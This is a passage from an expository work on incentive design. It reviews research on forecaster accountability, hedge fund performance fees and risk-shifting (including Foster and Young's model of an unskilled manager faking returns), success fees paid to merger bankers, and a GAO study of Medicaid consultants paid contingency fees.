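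In the simple version of the task, each feature of a phone added a fixed amount to its popularity. The right colour might add three points, the right shape two and the right number of buttons one. Students who expected to justify their methods did better than those held accountable for their accuracy. In one of the three studies, the typical error was 1.38 points on a ten-point scale for the first group and 1.71 for the second. In the complex version, the effect of each feature depended on the others, so the same colour could raise one phone from 1 point to 7 and lower another from 7 to 1. The two groups did about equally well on this version.

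De Langhe and colleagues explained this by distinguishing two ways of making a judgment. A person can work out what each feature contributes and add up the contributions, or remember similar cases and judge by resemblance. Having to justify a method encourages the first way, which works only if the outcome is the sum of those contributions. Having to justify their method mainly helped students who scored low on a reasoning test or described themselves as less analytical, presumably because the others were already looking for a rule.

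Questions about world politics look more like the complex version. Troop movements that signal an invasion in one country may be a routine exercise in another. If de Langhe and colleagues' results carried over to the tournament, the two kinds of accountability would produce about equally accurate forecasts. That is close to what happened among individuals on the early questions. The outcome group's later lead needs another explanation, such as its regular accuracy scores or the ten months it had to learn from them.

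### Attempts to repeat the laboratory results

The evidence for process accountability has weakened since the tournament. Sluga found almost no independent replications in the field. In one of the few, Schulz-Hardt and co-authors failed to reproduce a well-known finding by Simonson and Staw (1992) that people who answer for their methods put less new money into a failing project than people who answer for results.

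Sluga repeated the simple version of the phone task with students from the same subject pool, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. Students who had to justify their methods again did better, but the difference was about half as large as in the original study, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Sluga also asked for probabilities, as Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had done, and found no sign that process accountability improved them. Some randomly chosen students received a bonus that depended on their evaluation, so the study combined accountability with pay.

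In the same journal issue as the tournament results, Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their method with people who did not. Participants judged how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. In 20 of 250 practice rounds, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. This made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards. It did not make them more accurate, whether the features' effects simply added up or interacted, and it did not change how they approached the task.

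Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that answering for results may make people perform worse, and that having to justify a method may not help them. That would explain why people perform better under process accountability than under outcome accountability in experiments. But it is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where forecasters who answered for results did best, unless their regular accuracy scores more than made up for the harm.

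Everyone in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments also earned money for accuracy on every judgment, so the experiments in effect compared pay for accuracy alone with pay for accuracy plus a duty to explain. The tournament's outcome and hybrid groups differed in much the same way. In both comparisons, individuals who had to explain their judgments were not noticeably more or less accurate than those who didn't. In the tournament, though, readers changed their minds after reading the hybrid group's reasons almost as often as after reading the process group's. A client who already scores her forecasters on accuracy can therefore grade their reasons too with little loss of accuracy, and she gets explanations that other people can use.

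## Fund managers paid a share of the gains

A fund manager picks his own bets, unlike the forecasters in the tournament, who answered questions that somebody else had written. His investors can measure his results to the cent, but he controls how likely each result is by choosing the bets, so a good record is weaker evidence of his skill than they might think.

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools, mostly for institutions and rich people. Their managers usually charge a management fee of 1% to 2% of the fund's assets each year, plus a performance fee of about 20% of any gain above a benchmark, such as the return on government bonds. The customary combination of 2% and 20% is called "two and twenty".

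The performance fee works like a call option, a contract that pays its owner if a price ends above an agreed level and costs him nothing more if it ends below. Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund and receives 20% of any gain above a 4% benchmark. He can earn 6% for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 12% and losing 6%. The gamble returns only 3% on average, but it doubles his expected performance fee. The safe strategy earns him 20% of $2 million, or $400,000. The gamble earns him 20% of $8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $800,000. Choosing the gamble for this reason is called risk-shifting, because he changes the fund's risk to raise his own pay at his investors' expense.

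Most hedge funds have a high-water mark, which stops the manager from charging twice for the same gain. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) gives the example of a fund that grows from $100 to $200 and pays a 10% fee on the gain. If it then loses money, the manager earns no further performance fee until the fund passes $200. This protects investors who stay in the fund, but the manager still doesn't share their losses.

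### A manager with no skill

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how far a manager can exploit such a fee. In its hypothetical example, a manager named Oz, who has no investment skill, raises $100 million, charges two and twenty, and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least ten percentage points.

At the start of the year Oz sells 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet costs $100,000, its expected value, and pays the buyer $1 million if the event happens. He puts the proceeds and his investors' money, about $111.1 million in all, into Treasury bills that pay 4%, so he can always pay the buyers.

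Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of about 15.5%. Oz collects his $2 million management fee and a performance fee of about $2.3 million. After these fees the fund has still grown by 11.2%, so he can place larger bets the next year. If the event does happen, he pays the buyers $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. He can then close the fund and open another under a new name.

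Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years, and if he does, his investors may never find out what he did. Foster and Young calculated that his expected fees over the five years exceed $19 million. In an average year, the bets and the bills together earn about 4.4% before fees. Oz's fees take most of that, leaving his investors with less than half a percent. They could have earned 4% by buying the bills themselves.

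Foster and Young doubted that real managers use anything so transparent, but thought subtler versions were probably common. They cited an example from Andrew Lo, in which a manager sells insurance against the stock market falling by more than about 7% over the next one to three months. He makes steady profits until the market crashes. A manager who does this may sincerely believe he has found a good strategy. Agarwal and Naik (2004) found that the returns of many hedge funds that invest in shares resemble those from selling such insurance, although this doesn't show that the managers intended it.

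### The theorem

Let x be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a given year, so that x = 1.03 means it did 3% better. Foster and Young proved two things about a manager with no skill. He can produce any series of factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, each at least 1, with probability

1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

If the contract never makes him pay for bad results, his expected fees are at least as large a share of the fund's expected value before fees as those of a skilled manager who is certain to produce the same series.

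The proof generalises Oz's method. Suppose the fund holds w dollars and the manager wants to multiply it by x, leaving aside the benchmark's own return. He sells c bets, each of which pays $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, for what they are worth on average. To be sure of paying the buyers, he needs

w + c(1 − 1/x) = c,

which gives c = xw. With probability 1/x he owes nothing and the fund holds xw dollars, exactly his target. Otherwise the buyers take everything. If he does this every year, his chance of hitting every target is the product of the yearly chances.

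Let X be the product of all the factors, and M the total fees that a skilled manager would earn for that record. The unskilled manager collects M with probability 1/X and at least zero otherwise, so his expected fees are at least M/X. The skilled manager earns up to X times as much, but he also makes the fund worth X times as much on average. Investors therefore pay the unskilled manager at least as much per dollar of expected value, although he has added nothing to the benchmark's return.

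Foster and Young calculated how often a faked record survives:

| Yearly gain over the benchmark | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A skilled manager who can reliably beat his benchmark by 3% a year will have a ten-year record of doing so, but so will 74% of the managers who fake it. A skilled manager is therefore only 1.34 times as likely as a faker to have such a record. In the earlier example of careful and careless advice, success was 1.2 times as likely after careful work, which made paying for results very expensive. More frequent reports don't help, because a manager can fake a daily return as easily as a yearly one, and his chance of keeping up the record for ten years stays the same. Beating the benchmark by 20% a year for two decades would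 be strong evidence of skill, but an investor who insists on that will turn away nearly every skilled manager.

### Why holding back the bonus does not help

Investors could hold back all performance pay until the end. Suppose they wait ten years and then pay 20% of the fund's gain over its benchmark, and the benchmark doubles in that time. On a $100 million fund, a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and a 26% chance of collecting nothing. A clawback, which lets investors reclaim past bonuses after a loss, leaves him in much the same position, because he returns the money only if the fund crashes.

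Making the manager invest his own money in the fund doesn't help much either. His bets are fair, so on average his stake does as well as if he had bought the benchmark, and he still expects to collect fees from the other investors. He may also be able to cancel his share of the risk by placing the opposite bets privately.

Foster and Young thought penalties were the best of these remedies in theory. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million, which he loses if the fund crashes. A manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years could make an extra $3.44 million by investing that deposit himself, so he will run the fund only if his fees exceed that amount. An unskilled manager has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, which costs him $2.56 million on average, and a 74% chance of collecting the fees, so he also breaks even when the fees are $3.44 million. The break-even fee is the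 same for both managers whatever the deposit or record, so any penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers also deters skilled ones.

This last proof assumes that the unskilled manager doesn't mind risk. Many people would hesitate to accept a one-in-four chance of losing $10 million, while the skilled manager in the model faces no risk. A large deposit would therefore deter some unskilled managers, though not those most willing to take risks.

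In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using returns alone. They argued that deferred bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Anyone who saw that Oz held only Treasury bills and had to pay $111 million if a one-in-ten event happened would know, before the crash, what he was doing.

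Investors can judge a manager's process by looking at his positions, but only if they understand what they see. Foster and Young warned that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that managers cannot get around with options and similar contracts. Some schemes would be difficult to detect even in a detailed audit.

*Separating Skilled and Unskilled Fund Managers by Contract Design* (Kou, 2015) argued that a contract can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones if it requires the manager to put up his own money to absorb investors' losses and gives investors the right to know when the fund falls to a set level and to withdraw at once. First-loss schemes, in which the manager's money covers losses first, were already popular in China and were starting to appear in the United States. *Profit Sharing in Hedge Funds* (He and Kou, 2018) contrasts these schemes with the usual American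 contract, in which the manager covers none of the investors' losses.

The right to withdraw lets investors leave while the manager's money still covers their losses, which Foster and Young's deposit did not. This works only if losses build up gradually, because if a fund can lose nearly everything overnight, investors will find out too late. The contract also relies on accurate information about the fund's value between reports, which is a kind of transparency.

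### Do managers gamble when they fall behind?

Oz takes the same gamble every year, but most research on risk-shifting is about whether ordinary managers take more risk when they are becoming less likely to earn their fee. In the model from *PSAHARA Utility Family* (2024), as in an earlier one by Carpenter, a manager whose fund is just below its benchmark invests heavily in risky assets. Once the fund is above the benchmark, he moves most of it into safe assets to lock in his fee.

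Kazemi and Li (2007), in *Compensation Option, Managerial Incentives and Risk-Shifting in Hedge Funds*, looked for this pattern in a database of returns from 6,282 hedge funds between 1994 and 2005. They treated the performance fee as out of reach if a fund started the year below 90% of its highest value in the previous three years. They measured how volatile each fund's returns were in the second half of the year, relative to the stock market.

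Volatility was about 6% higher when the fee was out of reach than when it was within reach but not yet earned. It rose by about another 1% for each month the fund had spent below its earlier peak. These effects are modest, but a fund that had been below its peak for a year would be noticeably riskier.

When Kazemi and Li divided the funds by strategy, the effect was statistically significant only for funds that traded shares or invested in emerging markets. These funds can usually sell their assets quickly. Funds with hard-to-sell assets did not show the effect, and neither did small or young funds. This fits the idea that managers were raising risk on purpose, because a manager with easily traded assets can change the fund's risk within weeks. But investments can also become more volatile after they fall in price, even if the manager does nothing, and Kazemi and Li accounted for this only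 by adjusting for the fund's volatility earlier in the year.

An earlier study by Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found no such response to the high-water mark. Hedge funds that had done worse than average in the first half of a year did become more volatile in the second half, but this result was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how far each fund was from earning its fee. They suggested that managers fear having to close the fund and start again.

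*The Economics of Hedge Funds* models this fear. The manager has a profitable strategy and borrows to put more money into it. Even if he doesn't mind risk for its own sake, he borrows less after losses because he wants the fund to survive. With realistic figures, management fees make up most of his total pay in the model. If the fund closes, he loses both fees, so he has more at stake than the performance fee alone.

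Managers also compete for new money, and investors tend to give it to whichever fund did best. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2015) showed that this can make even skilled managers choose a bad investment. In its example, two firms can each buy a bond that pays a certain 5%, or one with a 60% chance of paying 5.1% and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The risky bond pays only 3.06% on average. But an investor has promised extra money to whichever firm earns more, and will split it if they tie.

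If its rival buys the safe bond, a firm wins 60% of the time by buying the risky one. If its rival buys the risky bond, the firm wins only 40% of the time with the safe bond, and can raise its expected share to half by buying the risky one too. Both firms therefore buy the risky bond, and everyone is worse off. A forecasting contest with a single prize has the same problem.

The investor can solve this problem by dividing the extra money in proportion to the difference between the firms' earnings, so that a narrow win brings almost no advantage. Lagziel and Lehrer proved that for any given set of investments, some plan of this kind works, but that no single plan works for every set unless it ignores results. An investor whose managers can always find new investments would have to keep revising the plan.

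### The American rule on symmetric fees

The US Congress banned one-sided performance fees in mutual funds, which are investment pools open to the general public, in 1971. It acted on the advice of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), out of concern about risk-shifting. Fund companies may charge a performance fee only if it is symmetric, meaning that they lose as much for falling short of the benchmark as they gain for beating it by the same amount. A symmetric fee is also called a fulcrum fee.

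The $100 million fund with a 4% benchmark shows what the rule does. Suppose the management fee is $2 million, the performance fee is 20% in both directions, and the company cannot lose more than its management fee:

| Strategy | Fund's average return before fees | Average one-sided performance fee | Average symmetric performance fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% for certain | 6% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
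| Equal chances of +12% and −6% | 3% | $800,000 | −$200,000 |
| Oz's bets | 4.4% | $2.1 million | $1.9 million |

The symmetric fee makes the ordinary gamble unattractive, but it barely affects Oz. When his fund crashes, his investors lose about $95 million and he loses $2 million. A symmetric fee protects investors against moderate risks, whose losses the manager can share, but does little about rare disasters.

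*The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds* (Servaes and Sigurdsson, 2020) describes a study by Golec and Starks of 35 growth funds that had to give up their one-sided fees when the rule was introduced. The funds took less risk afterwards, but they also lost assets and shareholders. Because the law forced the change, this is better evidence than a comparison between funds that chose different fees, although the sample is small.

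Symmetric fees don't remove every reason to change a fund's risk. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2003) studied 108 US funds that charged them and found that these funds picked stocks better than other funds did and had lower expenses. But the funds still took more risk after doing badly and less after doing well.

Theorists disagree about whether the rule helps investors. The model in *Incentive Contracts* supports adding a one-sided bonus, as long as investors choose the right benchmark. In that model, a manager paid a purely symmetric fee puts too little effort into research, and the bonus corrects this. *Carrot and Stick* challenges the common academic view that symmetric fees are a poor way to pay managers.

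### Bonuses inside mutual fund companies

The American rule applies only to the fees investors pay the company. The SEC requires funds to disclose how the company pays the person who picks the investments, but does not restrict that pay. Ma, Tang and Gomez collected the disclosures for 2006 to 2011 and found that about 79% of funds tied the manager's bonus to investment performance, usually measured over several years. These bonuses are one-sided, so most managers have a kind of incentive that the law forbids for the companies that employ them.

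The working paper *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance* (2016) reported results from more than 3,400 funds. Among funds that invested in a broad range of American shares, those whose managers had performance-based pay did better by 0.69 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk. Across all types of fund, the gap was 0.86 points. Managers with performance-based pay also changed their funds' risk less during the year, especially if their employers judged them over a longer period. Among the share funds, an evaluation period 1.2 years longer was associated with returns about 0.28 points higher.

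The performance result did not hold up in the final version, *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (2019), which found little evidence that any way of paying managers led to better results. By then the sample had grown to over 4,500 funds, and the analysis controlled for many features of the company, the fund and the manager. Ma and colleagues explain that companies seem to use performance-based pay where they have most reason to worry about a manager's conduct, such as when the company belongs to a bank or the manager has no large stake in it. If each company already picks the contract that suits it, funds with different contracts could perform equally well even though changing any fund's contract would harm it.

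Other research casts doubt on the finding about risk too. *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?* argues that one-sided bonuses give managers a reason to take more risk. Managers with such bonuses took more risk in the second half of the year when their fund was close to its benchmark at mid-year, which is where an option-like bonus makes extra risk most valuable. The effect was weaker the further the fund was from the benchmark in either direction. An average over all managers with performance-based pay could easily hide this effect, because many of them are either well ahead of the benchmark or too far behind to catch up.

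### What investors got for their money

European law allows one-sided fees, so Servaes and Sigurdsson could compare mutual funds that charged performance fees with those that did not. They studied stock funds sold in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 2001 to 2011, with over 100,000 yearly observations. Just over 7% of the funds charged a performance fee, typically 20% of the excess return.

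After fees and an adjustment for risk, funds with performance fees returned about 0.5 percentage points a year less than funds without them. Over half of the shortfall came from higher charges. The gap remained when Servaes and Sigurdsson compared funds run by the same manager, one with a performance fee and one without, so it was not simply due to worse managers charging such fees.

Most of the poor performance came from two groups of funds. The first used no market benchmark and charged for any return above zero or a low fixed rate, so their managers earned a fee whenever the stock market rose. The second chose an index that was easy to beat. Some funds also changed the terms after a bad year to make future fees easier to earn. Clients who pay for results need to choose how those results are measured, but these clients left that choice to their fund managers.

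Servaes and Sigurdsson found no sign that funds with performance fees were more volatile overall, or that they took more risk after a poor first half of the year. They did find some evidence that these funds took more risk when it would raise their fee the most. They did not recommend banning performance fees, because the main problem was the choice of benchmark.

*Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) may explain why the effect on risk is so hard to see. It uses much the same European data, including 1,573 funds with performance fees, and separates the immediate reward for good results from the fees a fund could expect to earn later. When a fund with a market benchmark earned an extra dollar for its investors, its performance fee rose by 8.5 cents on average, while its expected future fees rose by 20.2 cents because a successful fund grows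 and attracts new money.

The immediate reward encouraged managers to depart further from their benchmark, while the prospect of future fees discouraged this. A one-standard-deviation increase in the immediate reward raised this kind of risk by 0.065 standard deviations in funds with little to gain from future fees, but by only 0.005 in funds with much to gain. Both effects are small, and neither incentive clearly improved returns.

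Hedge funds provide somewhat better evidence for performance pay. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, in *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*, found that funds did better when their managers stood to gain more dollars from a rise in the fund's value, owned more of the fund, or were subject to a high-water mark. The percentage fee by itself didn't explain performance. These findings don't prove that the incentives caused the results, because better managers may be able to invest more of their own money and attract more from investors.

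*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) estimated the profits and fees of about 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The average contract set the performance fee at 19% of profits, but investors paid performance fees equal to 49.6% of their total profits before fees. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still collected performance fees of about 0.8% of their assets a year.

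High-water marks should have prevented much of this by making managers recover old losses before taking a share of gains again. But after bad results, investors tended to withdraw and managers tended to close their funds, so the losses were never recovered and investors lost the right to make them back without paying fees. Investors later lost about 60% of the gains on which they had paid fees.

Investors also pay for each fund's gains separately. An investor who makes $10 million in one fund and loses $6 million in another owes the first manager $2 million, half of her $4 million profit. She would have owed $800,000 if a single fund had made both investments. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to offer several strategies as separate funds, since they can charge for the ones that succeed without giving anything back for the ones that fail.

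## Merger advisers and consultants paid only on success

A fund manager's performance fee depends on gains, which his investors also want. But a banker who advises a company on an acquisition usually earns most of his fee when the deal closes, even if the price leaves his client poorer.

Suppose a bank will earn $10 million if a deal closes and nothing if it doesn't. Its banker believes the price is $50 million more than the target company is worth to his client. The advice that earns the bank most depends on the contract:

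| Contract | Bank's pay if the deal closes | Bank's pay if the client walks away | Advice that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million success fee | $10 million | nothing | Buy |
| $10 million flat fee | $10 million | $10 million | Either |
| 1% of the change in the client's value | −$500,000 | nothing | Walk away |

A banker on a flat fee loses no money by being honest, but he also has no financial reason to work hard, so he may never do the work that would have revealed the $50 million problem. With the 1% share he has only $500,000 at stake, but he has no financial reason to act against the client, because a share of the client's result, however small, earns him the most when the client does best.

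That is no longer true if the client adds the 1% share to the success fee. The banker would then recommend any deal he expected to lose the client less than $1 billion. To stop him from recommending the $50 million mistake, the client would have to raise the banker's share above 20%.

The bank must also share in losses. If it took 1% of gains and paid nothing towards losses, it would earn the most by recommending any deal with some chance of a gain, just as a one-sided performance fee rewards a fund manager for gambling.

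### What the contracts reward

Robyn McLaughlin, a finance professor, studied buyers' contracts with their investment banks in 195 tender offers made between 1978 and 1985. In a tender offer, the buyer asks the target's shareholders directly to sell their shares at a stated price. In the average contract, over 80% of the fee was due only if the purchase went through, according to the summary in Rau (2000), *Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments, and the performance of acquiring firms*. Only 6% of buyers paid a fixed fee. The other 94% paid one that depended on the number of shares bought or the value of the offer.

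Rau describes one contract in detail. In its failed attempt to buy Stanadyne, Emhart agreed to pay the bank Shearson Lehman $650,000 at the start and another $2.85 million on completion. If the price went above $40 a share, the bank would also get 0.6% of the excess, so it stood to earn more if its own client paid more.

Overpaying is a fairly sure way to get a deal done, as McConnell and Sibilkov (2016) point out in *Do Investment Banks Have Incentives to Help Clients Make Value-Creating Acquisitions?* In 1989 *Forbes* put the merger banker Bruce Wasserstein on its cover as "Bid 'Em Up Bruce", for pressing clients to pay whatever it took to win. Robert Campeau, who bought Federated Department Stores, said he raised his bid by $500 million partly because of his bankers' advice. If a bank's fee were 1% of the price, it would earn $5 million more from an increase of that size.

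Buyers can agree to a fixed dollar success fee, so that their bank isn't paid more when the purchase price is higher. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005), in *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*, note that fixed fees are more common for buyers than for sellers for this reason. But the bank still earns most of its money only if the client buys.

### Big banks, big success fees

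Rau wanted to know why some banks get so much more of this business than others. The busier banks might find better deals for their clients, or they might just be better at closing deals. He sorted the banks that advised buyers into the top five by value of deals, the next 15, and the rest. He also separated tender offers from mergers, in which the two companies negotiate terms.

| | Top five banks | Next 15 | Other banks |
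|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fee due only on completion, tender offers | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Share of fee due only on completion, mergers | 55% | 36% | 32% |
| Tender offers completed | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Mergers completed | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| Median premium paid, tender offers | 56% | 58% | 38% |
| Median premium paid, mergers | 37% | 36% | 42% |

The premium is how far the final price was above the target's share price four weeks before the announcement. The fee and premium figures cover deals completed from 1980 to 1991, and the completion rates cover deals announced from 1980 to 1994.

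In tender offers, the top banks had the largest success fees and closed the most deals. In both mergers and tender offers, banks that had completed a high proportion of their past deals later won more business. The banks' market share did not depend on how their clients' stock had performed after those deals.

The top banks also didn't seem to steer clients away from bad tender offers. Rau called a deal good if the buyer's shares beat the market in the three days around the announcement, and bad if they lagged it. Clients of the top five banks completed 65% of their good tender offers and 74% of their bad ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Clients of the next 15 banks completed 91% of the good ones and 81% of the bad ones.

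The most important finding for a client is that, in tender offers, the larger the proportion of the adviser's fee that depended on completion, the worse the buyer's shares did over the next 12 months. Rau's estimates imply that making an extra ten percentage points of the fee depend on completion went with a return about two percentage points lower. He found no such relationship in mergers, although he had only about half as many of them to study.

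The result for tender offers is suggestive but fragile. It rests on fewer than 140 deals, and it was no longer statistically significant when Rau measured returns against companies of similar size and valuation instead of the whole market. Clients may also offer bigger success fees in the hardest takeover fights, where the winner is most likely to overpay. Rau allowed for hostile bids and rival bidders, but he couldn't measure everything that makes a fight hard.

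Two other findings don't fit well with the idea that success fees lead banks to push clients into bad deals. The gap in premiums disappeared once Rau accounted for factors such as rival bidders and how the buyer paid, though he had only 30 tender offers from the smaller banks. Investors also reacted best to the top-five banks' tender offers, with the buyers' shares beating the market by about 3.1% around the announcement, compared with 0.3% and 0.1% for the other two groups.

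Tender offers and mergers may differ because success fees made up 66% of the average fee in tender offers but 39% in mergers, so banks had less to gain from closing a merger. Rau also suggested that buyers in mergers worry less about completion because they are negotiating with the other side. About 43% of the average merger fee went on formal opinions about the deal, or on opinions and advice together, compared with 2.5% in tender offers.

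### What is the bank for?

A success fee makes sense if the client has already decided to buy, because it gives the bank a reason to work hard to complete the deal. McLaughlin considered this explanation for why clients use success fees and rejected it, because clients like Campeau clearly relied on their bankers' views about what to pay. Rau was more sympathetic. He thought buyers used these fees largely to make sure deals were completed, and that the fees suited that purpose well.

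Both can be right about different clients. A board can safely pay a bank only for closing the deal if it has done its own valuation, but if it wants to know whether to buy, it shouldn't ask a bank that earns nothing when the answer is no. It could instead pay one adviser a flat fee for an opinion and another a success fee for closing the deal.

McLaughlin hoped that reputation would keep banks honest. In the example above, the banker will give up the $10 million if recommending the bad deal would cost his bank more than that in future business. Rau's results seemed to rule this out, since clients ignored how earlier clients had fared. Bao and Edmans (2011) found the same and were puzzled, because some banks' clients did consistently better than others'.

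Sibilkov and McConnell (2013), in *Prior Client Performance and the Choice of Investment Bank Advisors in Corporate Acquisitions*, reached the opposite conclusion with more data. They looked at deals from 1984 to 2011 and measured each bank's record by how its past clients' share prices had moved in the five days around their deal announcements. A bank whose record was one standard deviation better was about 9% to 10% more likely to be hired, and its market share grew by a similar proportion.

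Sibilkov and McConnell explained the disagreement partly by what the earlier studies had measured. Rau had tried to explain the level of each bank's market share, which changes slowly, whereas they looked at changes in it. Bao and Edmans had studied the choices only of buyers that had not used an investment bank for five years, which cut the sample by roughly 80%. When Sibilkov and McConnell applied the same restriction to the same years, their effect disappeared too, but it reappeared in the other samples they tried.

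A bank's record is only one of the things clients consider. Sibilkov and McConnell simulated a market with 50 banks, and when clients considered only past results, a single bank had all the business after two rounds. When clients also weighed other factors, such as existing relationships, ten banks typically had 65% of the market after 50 years, which is much closer to the real market. A bank with a mediocre record and loyal clients can therefore do well for a long time.

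This effect may be just large enough to outweigh a success fee. Sibilkov and McConnell also found that for each dollar a deal added to the client's market value when it was announced, the bank's value rose by 20.8 cents on average. If losses followed the same ratio, a deal that reduced the client's value by $50 million would reduce the bank's by $10.4 million, slightly more than the $10 million fee in the example.

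That probably gives reputation too much credit. A deal that investors like may also be more likely to close, which would raise the bank's value through the success fee alone. Sibilkov and McConnell also measured a bank's record by how investors reacted in the week of the announcement, so a banker who knows about a problem that investors will discover only a year later has much less to fear. Rau's tender offers show that results at the announcement can differ from results over the following year. The top banks' clients did best at the announcement, while the deals with the largest success fees did worst over the following year.

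### Banks that advise the seller

Success fees seem to work better for sellers than for buyers, because a seller wants a high price and its bank usually earns a fixed percentage of that price. The bank's interests can still diverge from the seller's when the deal might fall through.

Suppose a bank advising the seller of a company will earn 1% of the price if the sale closes. A buyer has offered $500 million, and the company is worth $450 million if nobody buys it. The seller could hold out for $525 million, with a 10% chance that the buyer walks away. Holding out is worth $517.5 million to the seller on average, so the seller should refuse the first offer. But the bank would earn $5 million if the seller accepted and only $4.725 million on average if the seller held out, so it has a financial reason to recommend accepting. Their interests differ because the bank earns nothing if the deal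 fails, while the seller keeps a company worth $450 million.

The seller's bank often also writes a "fairness opinion" for the board, a letter in which it states that the price is fair to the shareholders from a financial point of view. The letter doesn't address whether the price is the best available or whether selling is wise. Boards want it mainly as evidence that they took proper care, especially since a 1985 Delaware court ruling.

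The bank therefore has a financial interest in completing the deal it is judging, an arrangement most American states forbid for expert witnesses. CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, complained to regulators in 2005 that this gave banks a very large incentive to call a deal fair whatever the circumstances. Defenders replied that banks do reach unfavourable views, but the public never sees them because the banker warns the board before it votes, and the companies then renegotiate or abandon the deal.

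Calomiris and Hitscherich tested the complaint that success fees lead banks to approve low prices, using friendly cash takeovers worth more than $100 million announced between 1994 and 2002. If the complaint were right, sellers who paid more of the fee regardless of the result should have got higher prices, but they didn't. Banks also charged more in total when more of the fee depended on completion, as one would expect if they wanted compensation for the risk of earning nothing.

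This is somewhat reassuring about sellers' banks. But the fixed part of the fee was generally much smaller than the success fee, so the study mostly compared banks that had a lot to gain from completing the deal with banks that had slightly less to gain. It also covered only deals that closed, so it can't show whether success fees led boards to sell companies they should have kept.

### Consultants who take a share of federal money

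In the merger cases, the client can end up paying for something it doesn't want. By contrast, consultants who help American states claim federal health money are paid for something their clients want very much, and somebody else bears most of the cost.

Medicaid is the US health programme for people on low incomes. Each state pays hospitals, doctors and other providers, then claims part of the cost back from the federal government. In 2003 the federal share ranged from 50% to 77%, depending on the state. Many states hire consultants to find more they can claim, and pay them a percentage of the extra money. These contingency fees appeal to states short of cash, because the states pay nothing up front.

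*Medicaid Financing* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined these arrangements. In 2004 federal officials knew of 34 states that used such consultants to raise their federal payments, up from ten in 2002. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, because the second survey covered contracts going back to 1999.

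GAO looked closely at Georgia and Massachusetts, which it chose partly because they had many such projects:

| State, 2000–2004 | Extra federal money | Fees to consultants | Fees as a share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $1.5 billion | $82 million | 5.5% |
| Massachusetts | $570 million | $11 million | 1.9% |

Although the result was easy to count, Georgia and its consultant disagreed about how much of the money the consultant had brought in. They eventually settled on a fee of $81 million for the largest group of projects, part of it payable after 2004. Federal officials learned of the contract when a local newspaper reported the dispute.

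### The doubtful claims

GAO found problems in all five types of claim it examined. The largest sums came from extra payments to hospitals and nursing homes. Federal rules let a state pay these providers more than its normal rates, up to a ceiling, and claim back the federal share. Georgia's consultant designed a way to do this without the providers keeping most of the money.

Over three years, hospitals and nursing homes run by local governments sent the state $1.7 billion. The state added $1.2 billion of federal money and paid the providers $2.0 billion. This left the providers $357 million better off and the state with $844 million, which it used for its own share of Medicaid costs. Both gains came from the federal money. GAO called such payments "illusory", although the rules at the time still allowed them.

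The clearest breach of federal law involved children in state custody. Georgia paid private homes a daily rate to house, teach and treat them, and Medicaid could cover only the treatment. The consultant suggested basing the Medicaid claim on the homes' estimates of their treatment costs instead of on what the state had paid them. One home received $37 a day per child for everything, while the state agency billed Medicaid $62 a day for treatment alone. At 82 homes, about 43% of them, the agencies collected more from Medicaid for treatment than they paid the homes for all their services. The project brought in an extra $58 million over three years, and the homes' daily rate stayed the same.

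The other three types of doubtful claim were:

- **Case management.** Massachusetts received about $68 million in one year, and Georgia about $12 million, for coordinating the care of groups such as children in foster care or youth custody. Other state programmes already had to provide this service, and federal officials had refused similar claims from other states.
- **School health services.** In Massachusetts, federal auditors found claims for treating pupils who were absent on the day. They put the improper payments at $2.9 million, of which officials eventually disallowed $1.2 million.
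- **Administration.** Massachusetts charged its Medicaid programme for the whole salary of an official who also worked on projects for other states. Colorado and Virginia had claimed federal money towards the contingency fees themselves, which the rules generally forbid.

GAO did not conclude that contingency fees had caused all this. Most of the claims may have been legal, and both states insisted that theirs were. Federal policy was often vague or changing, and officials had approved some of the arrangements years earlier. States without consultants had made similar claims on their own. GAO had no comparison group of consultants paid flat fees, so its report shows what success fees can encourage but not how much difference they made.

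Few people could object. One federal analyst reviewed Georgia's claims, which came to about $1.7 billion a quarter. Georgia had a committee to vet the consultant's ideas. It rejected some, including a plan for two agencies to bill for the same client in the same month, but approved the payments for children's homes.

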